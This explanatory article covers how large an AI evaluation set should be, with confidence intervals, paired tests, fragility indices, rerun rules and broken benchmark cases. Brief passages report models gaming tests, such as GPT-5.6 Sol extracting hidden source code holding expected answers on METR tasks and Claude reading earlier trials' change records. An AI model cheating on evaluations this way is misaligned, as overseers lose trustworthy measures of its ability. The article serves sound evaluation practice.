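# How large an evaluation set should be, and which cases belong in it

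## What an evaluation set is for

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test cases that people use to grade an AI system and reach a decision about it. They may be deciding whether to release a new version or which of two models to buy, or checking whether a repair has broken something else. Developers also call it an eval suite or a golden set, or a benchmark when many organisations use it. How many cases the set should hold, and which ones, depends on the decision. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, published a best-practice guide called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide starts with the purpose of the evaluation, because that affects everything from the choice of benchmark to the scoring.

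Suppose a team runs a customer-support agent for an online shop. The agent is a large language model (LLM) with tools that let it look up an order, check a customer's identity, issue a refund or hand the conversation to a person. Version A is in service. The team has rewritten the agent's instructions and switched to a newer model, and must now decide whether to release the result, version B. This kind of decision is common. *CARE* (2026), an account of customer-service agents in production, describes a two-stage process. A candidate version must first pass an evaluation without real users. It then serves part of the traffic while the old version serves the rest, and the developers compare customer satisfaction over the same period. The evaluation set belongs to the first stage, when mistakes don't yet affect customers. Because every candidate is tested on the same frozen cases, their failure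 rates are comparable in a way that rates from live traffic are not.

### The parts of an evaluation

A case is one test with a defined input and a criterion for passing. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, describes a case that would suit the shop, in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. To pass, the agent must verify the customer's identity, issue a refund within a set limit and send a confirmation, in at most ten turns. At the end, the database must show a resolved ticket and a processed refund. The agent's replies must also show empathy, explain the resolution clearly and be based on the refund policy.

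A trial is one attempt by the system at one case. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so two trials of the same case may have different results.

A grader marks the trial as a pass or a fail, or gives it a score. It can be code, a person or another language model. Code can easily check whether the database contains the refund, but it is poorly suited to judging empathy. For that, the team might use an LLM judge, which is a language model that marks the reply against written instructions. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), for instance, GPT-4.1-Mini marks conversations about card deliveries as pass or fail on five points, including how the agent handles card reissues and how concise its replies are. In the shop's evaluation, a trial passes only if every grader passes it.

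The transcript is the full record of a trial, including the messages, tool calls and intermediate steps. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

The verdict is the decision the team makes based on the results. A flip is a change in one case's result between two runs, from pass to fail or fail to pass.

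### Five verdicts from the same results

Suppose the set has 200 cases and the team runs each case once on each version. Version A passes 174 (87%) and version B passes 180 (90%). The results differ on 16 cases. B passes 11 that A failed and fails 5 that A passed, a net gain of six. Whether this is good enough for a release depends on what the team wants to claim.

The team may only want to say that B's score clears a bar. If it decided beforehand that a release must pass 85% of the cases, B qualifies. The closer the true pass rate is to the bar, the more cases the team needs to be confident that the rate is above or below it. To say that B beats A, the team needs to establish that the 3-point gap is real, and small gaps take far more cases to establish than large ones.

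The team may also want to promise that nothing that used to pass now fails. B would break that promise, because it fails five cases that A passed, and its higher average doesn't help the customers affected. Adding cases helps test this promise only if they cover more of what customers rely on. For example, testing B on a thousand refund requests would not reveal that it can no longer cancel an order.

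The results support the claim that "about 10% of conversations will fail" only if the cases resemble a random sample of what the shop's customers send. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The estimate of generalized accuracy is less certain because it must account for chance in which questions ended up in the set. Generalized accuracy still covers only questions like those in the set. If the team had collected its cases from complaints, the results would probably overstate the failure rate among ordinary customers, however many cases there were.

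Finally, the team may want to say that a severe failure did not occur, such as the agent giving one customer's address to another. Finding no such failures in 200 cases does not rule them out. If the failure occurs in one of every 500 conversations, a random sample of 200 will miss it about two times in three.

Each of these verdicts needs a different number of cases, which helps explain why published advice on size varies so widely. Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 cases for a young project, where each change tends to have a large effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) concludes that new sets should have at least 1,000 cases, assuming their users want to detect differences of about 3 points. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends making the set that a team reruns at every change large enough to cover its workflows and known failures.

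### How far to trust a pass rate

B scored 90%, but another 200 cases of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score even if B were unchanged. Miller therefore treats the cases as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, and the pass rate as an estimate of how the system would do on all of it.

The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lies from the true value because of chance in which cases are drawn. For a pass rate *p* on *n* cases it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 2.1 percentage points when *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 200. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from roughly 86% to 94%. If the team repeated the evaluation many times with fresh cases, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true pass rate. The lower end of B's interval is only just above the 85% bar, so even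 the easiest of the five verdicts is less secure than it looks from the score alone.

This formula works badly on small sets. If B had passed 18 of 20 cases, the score would again be 90%, but the interval would run from 77% to an impossible 103%. If it had passed all 20, the interval would have zero width, which would wrongly imply that B never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both problems in a real set of 20 questions about tool use. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals still contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which has a slightly longer formula and is included in common statistics software. For 18 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%.

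A paired comparison of A and B looks at the difference between them on each case. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses an exam to explain why this helps. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second may have had easier questions. If both took the same exam, easier questions can't explain the gap, so it is stronger evidence that the second candidate is better. In the shop's evaluation, A and B agree on 184 of the 200 cases, so all the evidence about which is better comes from the other 16, the discordant cases.

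Accounting for the pairing reduces the standard error of the 3-point gap from 3.2 points to 2.0. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it takes no extra cases. Even with pairing, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −1 to +7 points, so B could be no better than A, or even slightly worse.

Miller gives a fictional example in which this kind of analysis changes the decision. A buyer is choosing between two models for coding and mathematics. The first leads on two of three benchmarks by about 3 points, and the second leads on the third by 2.5. Counting wins favours the first model, but both of its leads are within the noise, while the second model's lead, on a benchmark of 5,000 questions, is not. Real rankings have the same weakness. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, reanalyses a public ranking and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring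 models were not statistically significant.

### A score and a pile of failures

An evaluation run produces a score, which supports the verdict, and a set of failed trials, which someone can study to learn what went wrong. Adding cases makes the score more precise but leaves more failures to review. The following figures show both effects for a system that passes 90% of its cases, using Wilson intervals.

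| Cases in the set | Worth of one case | 95% interval for the pass rate | Failures to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 points | 70% to 97% | 2 |
| 200 | 0.5 points | 85% to 93% | 20 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 points | 89% to 91% | 200 |

In a set of 20, one flip moves the score by 5 points, so B's lead of 3 points could not appear. In a set of 200, one flip moves the score by half a point. The two columns on the right change at different rates. Ten times as many cases bring ten times as many failures but narrow the interval only by a factor of about three, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

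The team has reason to examine the pile because the score is sometimes wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case from τ²-Bench, a public benchmark for customer-service agents, in which a user cancelled two reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost in total. Two flights remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The grader failed it because it was looking for the text "1628", an error nobody could detect from the score alone. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, then 95% after a researcher found faults in the grading and the tasks and the model ran in a less restrictive set-up.

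Passes can also be misleading. In *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a talk write-up by the evaluation software company Arize, Anthropic's Marius Buleandra recalls a new model that beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis test. When he read the transcripts, he saw that the model tended to limit the number of rows in its database queries, which happened to avoid a bug in the test software. Most of the gain disappeared once he fixed the bug. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that researchers spent about $1,000 running an agent on TAU-bench, the forerunner of τ²-Bench, before an automated search of the transcripts showed that the agent's example file contained cases from the test itself.

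So the team has reason to read some of the passes too, which adds to the work. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to read every transcript from a large set. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, they suggest reading a sample that includes passes, fails and cases near the threshold.

### Regression sets and capability sets

The number of failed cases also depends on how hard the cases are, which the team can choose. A regression set consists of cases that the system already passes, and the team reruns it to check that they still pass. Anthropic expects a pass rate of nearly 100% on such a set, so any drop is a sign that something has broken. A capability set consists of cases that the system mostly fails at first, which leaves room to measure improvement. According to Arize, a regression set helps a team decide whether a release is safe, and a capability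 set helps it decide what to build next.

The shop's 200 cases contain both. Of the 174 that version A passed, version B passes 169, or 97%. Of the 26 that A failed, B passes 11, or 42%. These two figures are more useful than the overall 90% because they separate what B may have made worse from what it has improved. The five cases that A passed and B failed are the ones to read first. Some of these failures may be bad luck, since A might also fail a few of its 174 on a second run, but five transcripts are few enough for someone to read them all and compare them with A's.

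A fixed regression set can only catch failures that someone thought to include. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) therefore pairs such sets with monitoring of the live system, which can detect new kinds of failure. A capability set becomes less informative as the system improves, and once the system scores 100%, the set can no longer measure progress. Anthropic moves cases that have become easy into the regression set, where failing even one of them is a reason to investigate.

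## How few flipped cases can reverse a verdict

Luck can affect version B's gains as well as its losses, so before relying on a verdict, the team can find the smallest number of results that would have to flip to reverse it. This number is called the fragility index. An index of 1 means that a single case, run again or graded by someone else, could have reversed the verdict.

The term comes from medicine. Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, counted how many patients would need a different outcome before a clinical trial's result stopped being statistically significant. The same count works for any verdict that follows a clear rule. Whether a larger evaluation set makes the verdict harder to reverse depends on the rule.

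### Clearing a bar

Suppose a release must pass at least 90% of the cases. In a set of 20, the minimum is 18 passes. A system that scores 95% passes 19, so it still qualifies if one pass flips to a failure but not if two do, and its fragility index is 2. In a set of 200, the minimum is 180 passes. A system that scores 95% passes 190, so its index is 11. The index is always the number of passes above the minimum, plus one.

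A set of 200 cases is much safer than a set of 20 because chance moves its score less, even though eleven flips are a smaller share of 200 than two are of 20. If the system's true pass rate is 95%, it would fall below the bar about 8 times in 100 on a fresh random set of 20 cases, but only about once in 900 times on a fresh random set of 200.

If a system scores exactly on the bar, one flipped case is enough to fail it, whether it passes 18 cases of 20 or 180 of 200. If the team raised its bar from 85% to 90%, version B's index would fall from 11 to 1 with the same 180 passes.

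### Beating the old version

B's 3-point lead over A could be due to chance. The McNemar test, a standard way to check this, uses only the discordant cases. If the two versions were equally good, each discordant case would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin toss. The test's p-value is the probability that such tosses would split at least as unevenly as the discordant cases did, in either direction. By convention, a result is statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

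Suppose B gains six cases and loses none. Six fair coin tosses all favour B with probability 1/64, and all favour A with the same probability, so p = 2/64 = 0.031. If B gains five and loses none, p = 2/32 = 0.0625, which is no longer significant. A lead of six to nil therefore has a fragility index of 1. The p-value does not depend on the size of the set, so six to nil gives the same result in a set of 20, where it is a lead of 30 points, as in a set of 2,000, where it is a lead of 0.3 points.

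This is the exact version of the test. For *n* discordant cases, of which the weaker system wins *m*, it adds up the probabilities of getting 0 to *m* wins in *n* tosses of a fair coin, then doubles the total. The mid-p version then subtracts the probability of exactly *m* wins. This lowers the threshold for significance by one case, so five wins to none is significant but four to none is not.

| Cases gained | Cases lost | Exact p | Mid-p |
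|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.070 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.210 | 0.143 |

Adding a loss weakens the result more than removing a gain. If B leads by six to nil and one of its gains disappears, the mid-p result is still significant. If B instead fails one case that both versions had passed, the split becomes six to one, which is not significant under either the exact or the mid-p test. So the index of a six-to-nil lead is 1 even under the more lenient mid-p test.

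The choice between the exact and mid-p versions matters most for small numbers like these. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each would raise a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference. A test with a threshold of 0.05 should do so in at most 5% of comparisons. The exact test averaged 2% and never reached 4%. It is too cautious because its p-values move in large steps. With eight discordant cases, for example, only a split of eight to nil is significant, and chance produces that less than 1% of the time. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and peaked just under 5%, although its construction does not guarantee this. Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting the exact test. A team that follows their advice should choose the mid-p version before it sees the results, because the choice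 can decide a close comparison.

B's actual record of 11 gained and 5 lost is not significant under either version. The index can also measure how far such a result is from significance. Three flips would make it significant under the exact test, for instance if B had passed three of the five cases it lost, and two would be enough under mid-p. *Fragility measures for typical cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2026) gives results like this a negative index, which here would be −3 or −2.

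### A gate that allows no failures

For a regression set, a team may choose the strictest rule and block a release if any case fails. A release that passes has an index of 1, however large the set, because one flipped case would block it. Unlike a pass-rate bar, this rule becomes less reliable as the set grows, because each extra case is another chance of a stray failure.

Suppose B has broken nothing and each case passes 99.5% of the time. If cases fail independently, all *n* pass with probability 0.995ⁿ. That is 90% for 20 cases and 37% for 200, so with 200 cases the gate would block a healthy release almost two times in three. With 2,000 cases it would block practically every one. A team that sees this many false alarms is likely to stop investigating failures, including real ones.

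One remedy is to rerun a failed case and block the release only if it fails again. A healthy case fails twice in a row once in 40,000 times, so a healthy set of 200 now passes in 99.5% of runs. This adds little work, since on average only one case per run needs repeating. However, the rule also misses more real damage. If B has lowered a case's pass rate from 99.5% to 50%, a single trial would catch the problem half the time, and the new rule only a quarter of the time. The team can avoid most of this loss by rerunning the failed case ten times and blocking the release if it fails even once more. This catches the damaged case about half the time, as a single trial does, and still passes a healthy set in about 95% of runs.

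Some failures should still count even if the agent passes when the case is rerun. If the agent gave one customer's address to another, ten reruns without a leak suggest only that the leak is uncommon.

The team can instead allow a stated number of failures. Of 200 healthy cases, two or fewer fail in 92% of runs and three or fewer in 98%. If the team allows two failures, a release must pass 99% of the cases, and a release with no failures has an index of 3. However, this rule ignores which cases failed. If B now fails one case every time, it would still pass the gate about three times in four, because the other 199 cases usually produce no more than one failure. An allowance therefore suits a large set in which no single case matters much, while reruns are better when each case represents something customers rely on. With either method, the team has to write down the rule before the run so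 that it can't later pick whichever number lets the release through.

### What the index adds to a p-value

Walsh and colleagues reviewed 399 trials from high-impact medical journals whose abstracts reported a statistically significant result. In each trial, they changed patients in the group with fewer events, such as deaths, from "no event" to "event" until the p-value rose above 0.05. The number of patients they had to change is the trial's fragility index. The median index was 8, and the median trial size was 682 patients. A quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. In 53% of all the trials, the index was smaller than the number of patients lost to follow-up, whose outcomes the researchers never learned.

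That last comparison is the most useful one for evaluation sets, which also contain doubtful results, such as crashed trials and grades that a reader of the transcripts disputes. If the fragility index is 3 and a reviewer has found four wrong grades, the team should correct them before acting on the verdict. If the index is 30, the team can probably act on the verdict and repair the grader later.

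Critics of the index object that it only restates the p-value, and for a test of significance they are largely right. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that a positive index is equivalent to a p-value below the threshold, and that both measures are based on hypothetical outcomes of the same trial. *The Fragility Index in a Cohort of Pediatric Randomized Controlled Trials* found a strong negative correlation between the index and the p-value in 17 trials. *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it* adds that the index came into use without adequate simulations to support it.

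The evidence on the other side comes from a larger sample. *The fragility index*, a study of head and neck cancer trials, found that the index correlated only moderately with the p-value (*r* = −0.37) and more strongly with the number of patients (*r* = 0.51), while the p-value did not correlate with the number of patients. Two trials can therefore have similar p-values even though one result depends on far fewer people. In evaluation, a team that applies a bar or a no-failure gate usually calculates no p-value, so the index gives it a warning it would not otherwise have. The index is also a number of cases, so the team can compare it directly with the number of grades it doubts.

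A second objection is that the index counts the worst possible flips rather than likely ones. Alexander and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated trial in which 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 untreated patients had an event. The difference is not significant, but changing seven outcomes would make it significant. All seven would have to come from the 15 untreated patients who had an event, less than 2% of the trial. They propose a "stochastic" index based on groups of patients picked without regard to their outcomes. It is the smallest group size at which more than half of all possible groups contain patients whose outcomes, if changed, would reverse the result.

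How much this objection matters depends on the verdict. If B failed any one of the many cases that both versions passed, the verdict from its imagined lead of six to nil would be undone, so that verdict does not depend on a few unusual cases. With other verdicts, the decisive flips may be very unlikely. The shop's team can check how likely they are by running the same cases again, which doctors cannot do with patients. The worst case is also the right one to consider if people choose which results to exclude after seeing them, because they might exclude the ones that decide the verdict.

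### Rankings that depend on a few results

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest group of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model in public rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. Checking every group of votes would take far too long, so the researchers estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking in full. Recalculating confirmed the reversals they report, but they may have missed smaller groups.

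Removing just two votes from a historical set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved the lead from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version originally in second place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such a loss is very unlikely under the Bradley–Terry model, so it lowers a score much more than a loss to a close rival would.

The number of votes was a poor guide to how stable the rankings were. Removing 28 of 29,845 votes changed the leader in a ranking of image-reading models, and removing 18 of 10,501 did so in one for web development. The most stable ranking, based on MT-bench's 80 questions, was also one of the smallest. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the leader. They suggest that MT-bench's carefully written questions and expert graders explain the difference. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't enough to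 establish it, because MT-bench covered only six models and the researchers also found that rankings are more fragile when scores are close. Rankings from LLM judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those from people.

*Position* (Oh, 2026) examined whole tasks instead of single votes. It compared up to 20 leading models on each of ten public leaderboards, in fields from language and speech to time-series forecasting, for about 1,700 pairs in all. A pair counted as fragile if the model with the better average failed any of three tests. Its lead had to be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the two models' task-by-task differences, it had to win more than 60% of the tasks, and it had to keep its lead when any fifth of the tasks was removed. The share of fragile pairs ranged from 39% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, to 75% on one of the forecasting leaderboards.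 On MMLU, the share was highest among the top ten models, where claims to be the best are most common.

Oh found that verdicts on MMLU were about as fragile with 57 subjects as with 7, so adding more tasks did not help. Oh concludes that the tasks in a benchmark are too alike for more of them to help, and that the models have different strengths that an average hides.

Size still makes a difference. In absolute terms the larger set is sturdier, because a fifth of 57 subjects is eleven, while a fifth of 7 is only one. Pairs also reached statistical significance more often on MMLU's 57 subjects (75%) than on two leaderboards with eight datasets each (9% and 7%), although those cover other fields, so the comparison isn't clean. But while more subjects can make it clearer that one model has the better average, they can't make that model better at most subjects. All three of Oh's tests use proportions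 or ratios, and there is no reason to expect these to improve as a set grows. A model that wins 55% of subjects fails the 60% test with any number of subjects.

### When only a few cases matter

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, maintains a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software and research. It uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task. It then fitted a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

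Only tasks near that crossing help much in locating it. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes. For a model that also completes most hour-long tasks, those 82 add almost nothing to the estimate. The set also provides very little data on long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

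With so few informative tasks, a disagreement about grading can change the result greatly. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's standard practice, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no results.

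Sol is slightly behind Opus 4.6 on the first estimate and far ahead on the other two. METR considers none of the three robust. Its own 228 tasks were inconclusive, so it judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

Adding tasks of the right length can narrow the interval around an estimate. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, it raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The new mix of tasks also changed some estimates. GPT-5's rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although METR attributes part of these changes to random noise and a little to new test software.

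Long tasks are hard to produce. Replying to the April critique, a METR researcher agreed that the shortage was a real problem but said money alone would not solve it. METR had helped build another set of long tasks, MirrorCode, and models seemed to have mastered part of it while it was still in development. The researcher also defended comparisons between models, which are generally more reliable than the wide intervals suggest because every model faces the same tasks. In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

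## Why a case passes on one run and fails on the next

A fragility index is the number of flips that would reverse a verdict, but how likely those flips are depends on what causes them. Suppose the shop's version B passes a refund case on Monday and fails it on Tuesday, although nobody changed the agent. There are four likely explanations. The agent may have behaved differently, because language models choose their words partly at random. The grader may have marked two equally good trials differently. The case may be ambiguous, so that the agent passes only when it happens to guess what its author had in mind. Or the test environment may have failed, for example if the order database timed out.

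| Cause | How to recognise it | Do more cases average it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own randomness | Fresh trials from a clean start differ, and the transcripts show different behaviour | Yes |
| Grader error | The same transcript gets different grades, or an expert disagrees with the grade | Only random slips, and even these can shift the score |
| Ambiguous or broken case | Experts disagree about what should pass, or valid solutions fail | No, if the new cases have similar faults |
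| Unstable environment | Failures cluster in time or on one machine, with errors such as timeouts | Only if the failures are independent and equally likely to affect every version |

### Finding the cause

The easiest check is to grade the saved transcript again. The transcript hasn't changed, so a different grade must come from the grader. A grader that makes the same mistake every time will pass this check, so someone also has to compare a few grades with their own judgement.

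If the grade stays the same, the team can rerun the case several times. If the agent verifies the customer's identity in only some of those runs, the variation comes from the agent. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a research review, also lists hardware as a source of variation. Small rounding differences between computations can change which word a model picks, and therefore the rest of its output.

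Each rerun must generate a new answer, not return a stored one. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that 99.8% of repeated judgements were at first identical to the last character, because an intermediate service had stored the first answers and was returning them. This made the judges look almost perfectly consistent, and it could make an unreliable agent look reliable in the same way.

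Problems in the environment often affect several trials at once. Anthropic's examples include leftover files, cached data and a shortage of memory. If one database outage causes 20 failures, the usual standard error will be too small because it assumes 20 independent results. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes from earlier trials. Each trial should therefore start from a clean copy of the environment.

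A reference solution, a stored answer known to be correct, helps detect environment faults and broken graders, because the agent is not to blame if that solution fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tests in the original SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, that could fail because of the operating system or Python version. The team can rerun trials that crash for such reasons, but it needs a rule that applies equally to both versions of the agent. Some timeouts are the agent's own fault, such as when it repeats the same search until time runs out.

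Ambiguity is harder to detect because it can look like randomness in the agent. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, whose instructions required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. An agent that chose a different location each time would pass some trials and fail others. More trials would measure its pass rate more precisely but wouldn't reveal that the instructions were at fault. Anthropic considers a case good if two experts would independently agree on whether a trial passes. It also advises checking any case that a leading model fails every time across many trials, since such a case is more often broken than too hard.

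### How much repeated trials help

Miller separates two sources of uncertainty in a score. For *N* cases with *K* trials each:

variance of the score = (variance between cases + average variance within a case / *K*) / *N*

The variance of the score is the square of its standard error, and it has two sources. Variance between cases arises because some cases are harder than others, so the score depends on which ones are in the set. Variance within a case arises because the same case can pass on one run and fail on the next. If a case passes with probability *p*, the variance within it is *p*(1 − *p*) for a single run, which is zero for a case that always passes or always fails and highest, at 0.25, for one that passes half the time.

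Suppose 70 of 100 cases always pass, 10 always fail and 20 pass half the time. Two runs agree on the 80 stable cases and differ on about half of the other 20, so about 10 cases flip even though nothing has changed. Across runs, the score has a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25) = 2.2 points. Running each case four times and averaging the results reduces this to 1.1 points.

The shop's versions A and B differed on 16 of 200 cases. If 32 of the 200 cases each passed half the time, two runs of the same version would also differ on about 16. The team can check for this by running A twice and comparing the results before it concludes much from the five cases that A passed and B failed.

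In the example with 100 cases, the variance between cases is 0.11 and the average variance within a case is 0.05. Miller's formula then gives these standard errors:

| Cases | Trials per case | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.3 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.0 points |

For the same number of trials, adding new cases helps more than repeating existing ones, because new cases reduce both parts of the variance while repeated trials reduce only one. How much repetition helps depends on how unpredictable the cases are. In Miller's example, the cases' pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Running each case twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds.

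Extra trials may still be a better use of money than new cases if new cases are expensive. For a fixed budget, the best number of trials per case is the square root of [(cost of a new case / cost of a trial) × (variance within cases / variance between cases)]. If writing and checking a case costs $20 and running a trial costs 50 cents, the best number in this example is about four.

Extra trials also help more when the team is judging only the cases in the set, as with a regression set. The variance between cases then doesn't matter, because the team isn't using them to estimate performance on other cases. That leaves only the 2.2 points from rerunning, which four trials cut in half.

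The third situation is a comparison of two versions on the same cases. Much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out, so randomness within cases makes up more of the remaining variation. Miller calculates the smallest true difference that a set of 198 cases would detect 80% of the time. It is 13.2 points with one trial per case and 7.5 points with ten. By the same formula, a team running each case once would need about 600 cases to detect a 7.5-point difference, but it would run only about 600 trials instead of 1,980.

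If the team treats four trials of 100 cases as 400 independent results, it underestimates the standard error. In the example above, it would get 2.0 points instead of the correct 3.5. Miller recommends averaging the trials of each case and calculating the standard error from those averages.

Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each word, unless the team wants to study the model at that lower temperature. Suppose that at temperature zero each of the 20 uncertain cases either always passes or always fails. Two runs would then agree completely, but the score could be several points away from the agent's usual average, and rerunning the set would not reveal this. In one of Miller's examples, which uses true/false questions, lowering the temperature alone raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

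When a model answers questions in a single word, a sound way to remove the variance within cases is to use the probability it gives to the correct answer as the score. This doesn't work for an agent that reasons at length or uses tools.

### One success or consistent success

A team that runs several trials per case can also measure consistency. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all of them do. If an agent passes a case 75% of the time, its pass@3 is 98% and its pass^3 is 42%. Anthropic recommends pass@*k* for tools where one good answer is enough, such as a program that proposes several solutions for someone to choose from. It recommends pass^*k* for agents that must work every time, including those that serve customers.

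The team has to calculate these figures for each case and then average them. The set above, with its 70 reliable cases, has an average pass rate of 80%, a pass^4 of 71% and a pass@4 of 89%. If every case passed 80% of the time, the average would be the same, but pass^4 would be 41% and pass@4 almost 100%. An agent with these second results is slightly unreliable at everything, while the agent in the first example has a few weaknesses that someone could fix.

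Estimating these figures with any precision takes more than *k* trials. Suppose a case passes seven trials out of ten. Cubing 0.7 gives a pass^3 of 34%, but this method overestimates on average. An unbiased estimate is the fraction of all possible groups of three trials in which all three passed. Here that is 35 of 120 groups, or 29%.

The average pass rate, not pass^*k*, is the better guide to the share of customers who will have a bad experience, because a customer who contacts the shop once gets one trial.

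### Broken cases

Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, rose from 42% to 95% after broken cases were fixed and the set-up was made less restrictive. The set-up may explain part of the rise, but the example shows how much broken cases can distort a score. The grader expected 96.124991… for one answer and rejected 96.12. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness, so nobody could have reproduced the expected result exactly. Adding more cases with the same faults would have narrowed the score's margin of error without correcting the distortion.

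A paired comparison doesn't always remove the error either, because a broken case can affect two systems differently. Anthropic mentions tasks in METR's set where the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader passed only models that exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions, including Claude, did worse than models that ignored them.

OpenAI has audited two widely used sets of programming problems. In both, a model must change real software, and hidden tests check the result. The first, SWE-bench Verified, is a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original, and OpenAI kept 500.

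In OpenAI's February 2026 audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The tests for 35.5% were too strict and rejected working solutions. One required a function name that was not in the problem description. The tests for another 18.8% checked for things that were not in the description. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three although the description included only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

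OpenAI chose these problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included information about a later version of the software, which contained the detail the tests required. A pass on a broken case can therefore be a sign that the answer was in the model's training data.

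OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Five engineers also examined each flagged task separately, and based on their reviews, 249 were broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because the detailed reviews covered only the flagged tasks.

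The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of that score came from broken tasks. Models could pass some broken tasks because the tests accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. A team that investigates only failures would miss such faults.

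### When the judge prefers one system

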